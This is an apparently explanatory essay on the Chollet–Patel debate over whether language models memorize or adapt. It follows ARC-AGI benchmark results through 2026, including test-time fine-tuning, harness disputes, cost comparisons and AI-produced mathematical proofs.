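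Chollet argued from human variation that progress requires a better architecture. He said that differences in intelligence are mostly genetic and that no amount of training data would turn an unintelligent person into Einstein. This is an argument against relying on more data, but scaling also means adding parameters. Patel pointed out that brain size correlates somewhat with intelligence, so some of the inherited difference may be a difference in scale.

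### Two meanings of "memorization"

The discussion became most heated over the word "memorized". Patel objected that nobody would say a child who can solve any algebra problem has memorized algebra, and that Chollet was using the word only because a machine had the skill. Chollet answered that he would also use it for people, because someone who learns to add has memorized a program and reapplies it instead of working out the method afresh for each sum.

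For Chollet, memorization includes having a general procedure that works on numbers the learner has never seen. Patel would call that learning, or generalization. Because of this difference, some of Patel's evidence did not address Chollet's claim. Patel cited a test by the company Scale AI, which had written new questions in the style of GSM8K. Some models did worse on them, but leading ones such as Claude and GPT did as well as on the originals. This is good evidence that the leading models had not memorized the answers. But Chollet claimed that they had memorized the methods, and new questions of the same type would not reveal that.

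JWS attributes the misunderstanding to different ideas of intelligence, since Patel judges a system by what it produces and Chollet by how it gets there. JWS thinks Chollet won the exchange, and that Chollet's deeper claim is that the world is too unpredictable for any stock of patterns to cover.

However, Patel legitimately complained that Chollet called it interpolation whenever a model coped with something new. No outsider can search all of a model's training data, so a critic can always suppose that the data contained the right template, as Chollet did with Kalamang. Chollet's view can be tested only on tasks that are very unlikely to have a stored solution, so his argument depends heavily on ARC and on how original its puzzles are.

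### Jack Cole's system

The best ARC result at the time came from a language model, and Chollet and Patel each thought it supported his own position. Jack Cole and his team had scored about 35 percent with a model of 240 million parameters. Patel stressed how small that was. The leading models were about a thousand times bigger, and scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly at first and then quickly to near the maximum. He suspected that Cole's model needed so much practice material only because it was so small.

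Chollet noted that Cole had trained the system on millions of generated ARC-like puzzles, whereas a child needs only core knowledge to solve one for the first time. Cole also fine-tuned the model on each test puzzle, training it further on that puzzle before it answered. Without this step, Chollet said, the score was 1 or 2 percent. In 2024, an ordinary language model's parameters stayed fixed after training. Chollet thought Cole had overcome this limitation and was doing a form of program synthesis, in which the fine-tuning made shallow combinations of millions of stored building blocks.

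Cole and Osman (2025), in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater*, explain how the fine-tuning works. The system treats one of a puzzle's demonstration pairs as if it were the test, which gives it a practice puzzle with a known solution. It makes many more by changing the colors, rotating or reflecting the grids and reordering the examples, and trains on them briefly. For the real test, it solves several rotated and reflected versions, turns the answers back and chooses the most common one. These are the scores on the private puzzles, in percent:

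| Model | Share of training data used | Neither method | Voting only | Fine-tuning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | About 10% | 0 | 5 | 12 |
| Base | All | 5 | 13 | 39 |
| Large | About 10% | 10 | 18 | 26 |

Fine-tuning tripled the base model's score, so Chollet was right about its importance. But he understated what the models could do without it, since the large model reached 18 percent with voting alone. In Patel's favor, the large model also beat the base model on both tests without fine-tuning, despite having seen only a tenth of the training data. The base model did better once both had fine-tuning, but the difference in training data makes it impossible to tell how size affected that result.

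Cole and Osman say practice on ARC-like puzzles teaches a model habits such as preferring simple rules and checking a hypothesis against every example, and even the basic fact that the grids come in pairs. They deny that it merely leaks memorized solutions into the model. Chollet accepted that a model needs some introduction to the format, but thought core knowledge was far too basic to require tens of millions of puzzles. His formula counts both useful habits and stored solutions as priors, though habits contain much less of the answer to any one puzzle.

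The system also raises a problem for Chollet's preferred remedy. It adapted to new puzzles by gradient descent, which he thought needed too much data, and in early trials Cole and Osman got better results when the model drew the answer directly than when it wrote a program. Chollet could reply that the test puzzles were no longer very new to a system that had trained on millions of similar ones.

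### Where they part

Both men accepted that models generalize to some degree and that people rely heavily on memory, but they still disagreed about whether a model ever builds a new solution. Patel suggested that the middle layers of a network might already be doing program synthesis by combining stored circuits into a program for the problem in the prompt. Chollet replied, "Possibly. Why not?", but said that in that case he would expect models to solve ARC. Patel conceded that this was a fair point.

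Chollet and Patel also disagreed about how hard it would be to add test-time adaptation, the learning, searching or reasoning that a system does on a new task after its main training. Patel's friends in the field did not believe that scale alone was enough. They expected to add deliberate reasoning within a couple of years by rewarding models for chains of thought that ended in correct answers, and they thought a scaled-up model's knowledge would make this fairly straightforward. Chollet called adaptation "the important part" and considered scaling up the memory the easy part. If he was right about adaptation's importance but wrong about its difficulty, scaling alone would not produce AGI, but the forecast that scaled models with a few additions would soon reach it would be largely unaffected.

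Many researchers shared Chollet's doubts at the time. In a community survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76 percent of respondents thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The survey had 475 respondents, 67 percent of them mainly in academia and 19 percent in corporate research. They could choose which topics to answer questions on, and only about 55 percent answered those on reasoning, so the 76 percent figure may be based on fewer than 475 people. Of those who answered the reasoning questions, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, a tradition that includes program search. These opinions date from early 2025, and the field has changed quickly since.

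Patel and Chollet still disagreed about whether most work requires intelligence. Patel asked what good intelligence is if developers can train a model on everything that supposedly requires it. Chollet agreed that memorization could automate almost any task that stays the same, and that "potentially" this included most jobs. But he thought programmers deal with novelty all the time, that an employer would probably notice on the first day if a new programmer were a language model, and that there would be more software engineers in five years. These answers let him explain the outcome whether or not models take over programming. If they do, he could conclude that they had learned to adapt or that the work was more repetitive than he had thought. The number of engineers is also a poor test, since cheaper software may increase the demand for it.

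Chollet said he would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the spot to a task that was truly new relative to its training data. He doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent on ARC within a year, but when Patel asked whether such a score would put the field on track for AGI, he said, "Quite possibly, yes." His condition was that developers must not have tried to anticipate the test when training the model, because if they generated hundreds of millions of puzzles, some would overlap with the hidden ones. He accepted letting the model write and run code. He said a solution that met his condition would probably be a huge milestone, but not necessarily AGI.

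## What AI systems have since done on ARC, and what it shows

### Whether models can adapt to new tasks

Within a week of the podcast, a language model reached 50 percent on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation tasks. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write about 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and chose among those that reproduced the demonstrations. This was close to the method Chollet had recommended, because a neural network proposed programs and a mechanical check rejected the wrong ones. During the 2024 contest, the best offline entry raised the record from 33 to 55.5 percent. ARC Prize (2024) noted that systems using commercial models improved at about the same pace, despite having 1,000 times the computing budget.

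A bigger jump came in December 2024 with o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. ARC Prize tested it on 100 semi-private tasks (*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, 2024). It scored 75.7 percent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing power. Chollet said o3 showed "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models" (quoted in Willison, 2024).

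Six months earlier he had doubted that a language model would reach 80 percent within a year. Only the expensive run did, and OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training tasks, so it is debatable whether the result met his condition that developers not anticipate the test. He still changed his assessment, writing on Bluesky in January 2025 that passing ARC-AGI-1 showed a system had some fluid intelligence but revealed little about how much.

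Chollet and colleagues reported in May 2025 that o3 scored 3 percent on ARC-AGI-2, which suggested that it had little intelligence by Chollet's definition. By December, however, the start-up Poetiq had reached 75 percent on the benchmark's public tasks by adding its own prompts and code to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. This cost less than $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

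The same thing happened faster with ARC-AGI-3. R&D World reports that every leading model ARC Prize tested scored below 1 percent when the benchmark launched in March 2026. These are later scores on the semi-private games, in percent. The adapted harness lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.5 | – |
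| July | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7.8 | about 30 (estimate) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 30.2 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| By December | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3 | 100 |
| By December | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 49.8 | 97.5 |
| By December | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2 | – |

The December figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The estimate for Sol is OpenAI's own, as quoted by intenex, a commenter on Hacker News.

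The models had to discover the rules and goals of games their developers had never seen, so these scores are strong evidence that the models can adapt to new tasks. It's less clear how new the tasks were. Developers had 25 public games to study from March onward and could have built thousands of similar ones for practice, as ARC Prize believes some did with the grid puzzles. Outsiders can't tell whether they did.

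### The dispute over the harness

Sol's 7.8 percent puzzled OpenAI, because the same model had proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a graph theory problem that had been open since the 1970s. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to two features of the official harness. After every move, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning and kept only the past moves and brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn. It also dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters.

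OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning retained and with compaction, which summarizes the older part of a long conversation instead of deleting it. Sol scored 38.3 percent, up from 13.3, and produced one-sixth as much text. OpenAI argued that this was the fairer test because it trains and deploys its models to work this way. It also estimated that the average human tester would score 48 percent on these games, within the range momom2 had guessed.

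ARC Prize gives all companies' models the same minimal harness, and each model has to decide what is worth writing down. ARC Prize keeps the harness simple because it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions, and because a more elaborate harness can contain its builders' knowledge of the test. Noqta, a software company, cites an experiment in which ARC Prize tuned a harness to particular public games, and Opus 4.6 then scored 97.1 percent on one game and 0 percent on another.

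Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowed general-purpose settings available to any customer. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but considered this acceptable if ARC Prize clearly reported the settings and costs. ARC Prize now publishes results from both harnesses.

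The adapted harness seems better for comparing models with people, because no human tester had to forget their reasoning after every move. The standard harness tests more narrowly whether a model can keep adequate notes, but it does so in the same way for every company. Comparing a score from one harness with a score from the other is misleading. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that many reports set Astra's 99.9 percent beside Sol's 7.8, including one by her own outlet, The Next Web. The improvement was from 7.8 to 62.7 percent on the standard harness, and from about 30 to 99.9 percent on the adapted one. Constantin wrote after OpenAI had revised five of the metrics it published at Astra's launch, and she still gives 62.7 and 99.9 as ARC Prize's results.

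### What produced the gains

Scaling up pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, did little by itself to raise ARC scores. By Chollet's figures, the score on ARC-AGI-1 rose from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o four years later. The Decoder reported in 2025 that GPT-4.5, a very large model without extended reasoning, scored 0 percent on ARC-AGI-2. In *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence*, Chollet (2025) said that large-scale pretraining had "plateaued on true generalization."

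The breakthrough came when developers also trained models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for chains of thought that lead to correct answers. Patel's friends had predicted this in 2024. Chollet was therefore right that pretraining was not enough, but test-time adaptation was much easier to add than he had expected.

Test-time reasoning clearly helped o3, whose score rose by 12 points when it had more computing power. Its contribution to Astra's score is harder to judge. ARC Prize ran the model at several levels of reasoning effort:

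| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the adapted harness, the reasoning setting made almost no difference to the score, which suggests that most of the ability was already in the trained model. But runs with no reasoning effort cost more than runs at maximum effort, so Astra may have compensated by writing longer visible notes or making more moves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, but gives no way to separate their contributions.

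The procedure a model follows can matter as much as its training. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. With this procedure, or harness, Sol scored 95.35 percent on the public games, compared with 13.3 percent on the standard harness and 38.3 percent with OpenAI's settings. Sol's parameters were the same in all three cases. Zeng and colleagues reran games that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, which raised the total somewhat. They also designed the harness for ARC-AGI-3, so by Chollet's definition some of the credit belongs to them.

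Astra did something similar without being told to. ARC Prize found that it invented a compact notation for each game to record object positions, rules and planned moves. For example, it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west" to record the turn, the player's position, what the player was carrying and the direction the player faced. In a different harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own tools. For a maze game, it started with a program to find routes, then added others for combat and to predict the guards' movements.

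Chollet had said that intelligence required building new programs, and Astra's tools are new programs. But he had imagined that a search system guided by neural networks would build them, whereas here a language model did, and he had called language models an off-ramp from the path to general intelligence. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has long argued for combining neural networks with symbols, also felt vindicated. But in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) said the key question was how robust this ability is, and complained that the public knows little about how the system works.

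There was some evidence from the grid puzzles that models' abilities were not robust. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, and colleagues had models from 2025 state their rules for ConceptARC puzzles. The models' rules captured the intended idea less often than people's did, and often relied on superficial features of the grids. ARC Prize argued in *ARC Prize 2025* that leading models still reasoned well only in areas their training had covered. Astra's results on the games count against this claim, unless its training included many similar games.

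### How efficient the systems are

On ARC-AGI-3, using the adapted harness at maximum reasoning effort, Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. Before the benchmark launched, ARC Prize wrongly expected the number of actions to keep separating people from AI, because even a system that could finish the games might need far more exploration. ARC Prize now says that once a leading model understands a game, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

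In the terms of Chollet's formula, Astra seems to have needed no more experience than people did. The comparison probably overstates Astra's efficiency a little, because the human figures include moves wasted by players who already understood the game. A machine that calculates the shortest route avoids those moves without having learned any faster.

People were still much cheaper. ARC Prize paid its testers $115 for a 90-minute session, or about $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each game completed. Astra's maximum-effort run on the adapted harness cost $17,332. The semi-private set contained at most the 110 games that are not public, so the run cost at least about $158 per game, roughly nine times the cost of a game completed by a person. ARC Prize also calculated that the energy a tester's brain uses on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity.

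Chollet's formula requires a figure for Astra's priors, which nobody outside OpenAI can estimate. If Astra was trained on thousands of games with similar mechanics, that figure would be high and Astra's measured intelligence would be lower. If it wasn't, Astra learned the games about as efficiently as people do, by Chollet's standard.

The systems entered in ARC Prize's contests are far cheaper to run. They work offline on limited hardware, and ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* gives their budget as $50 for 120 tasks, or about 42 cents each. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 winner scored 24 percent on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at 20 cents per task. In the results announced on December 4, 2026, four teams passed 85 percent, and Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2 earlier in 2026 at $13.62 per task.

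Tufa Labs, which came second on ARC-AGI-2, won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with a score of 72.56 percent. An earlier version of its system used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion parameters that wrote Python code as it played. ARC Prize reports that the team's hand-built tools made the results worse, while better base models improved them. This favors a modest version of the scaling argument, in which a general model, not necessarily an enormous one, learns enough in training to make special-purpose tools unnecessary.

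The $50 budget covers only the computing power used during the test. Teams can do as much training as they like beforehand, and the 2025 winner had practiced on artificial puzzles. A low cost per task is therefore no evidence of few priors. A few small systems are more informative because their makers disclose everything that went into them:

- **Training from scratch:** Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained a small network for an hour and a half on one graphics card. It learned only from ARC puzzles, including the demonstrations of the ones it had to solve, and scored 44 percent on the public evaluation tasks. It scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2.
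- **No neural network:** Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, built a program search around hand-written versions of core knowledge. It scored 13.33 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task. Combined with the 2025 winner, it scored 31.53 percent on the contest leaderboard.

Faisal reports that in the 2026 contest, a model with 76 million parameters, also trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. All of these systems are far less skilled than the best language models, but they could still do well by Chollet's formula because they began with so little knowledge. Vakde argues that the training puzzles contain every concept the evaluation puzzles need, so even his network had part of each solution in advance.

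### Beyond puzzles

If Astra's ability were specific to small games, it would not matter much for AGI. Mathematics is a useful comparison because nobody can train a model on the answer to an open problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. "Why would you ruin your career?" (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. A single agent would have needed about a century to work that many hours.

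The proof is hard to reconcile with Chollet's 2024 view that language models are very poor at building solutions they haven't stored. But the source of its main idea is disputed. According to Live Science, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the agents only carried out a human idea.

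Whoever had the idea, we can learn little from the proof about efficiency in Chollet's sense, because nobody has measured how much the agents relied on the mathematical literature or on any feedback from a proof checker during the search. As Faisal summarizes it, ARC Prize's interpretation is that leading AI systems can exhaustively work through open problems once somebody has formalized them. Marcus was more cautious about a large batch of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the system could be a real step toward AGI or just a "clever leveraging of Lean and synthetic data" (Lean is software that checks proofs).

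Commercial video games are closer to ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which Sol beat a randomized challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's training data ended. But the game is a sequel, so Sol could have learned a lot about it from discussions of the original.

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to think that the AGI era had begun (Bauschard, 2026, *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*). Bauschard notes that this is a claim about how people will look back on the period, and that Brockman did not say OpenAI had measured AGI and found it. Marcus replied that success on ARC-AGI was impressive but did not prove AGI, and he expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

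Marcus also has a bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage about AI's progress on ten tasks by the end of 2027. gleem reproduces the list in *On Progress Toward AGI*, a physics forum discussion. One task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. In September Marcus knew of no AI that had done any of the ten, but Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that AI may soon manage the video game task.

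Chollet's foundation takes a position between the two. In its analysis of Astra, which Chollet reviewed before publication, the foundation describes a step change in capability and "meaningful progress towards generalization", but does not claim that Astra is AGI. Chollet's prediction that there would be more software engineers in five years can't be checked until 2029. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, and Faisal reports that its tasks will require AI to come up with new ideas instead of applying known ones.
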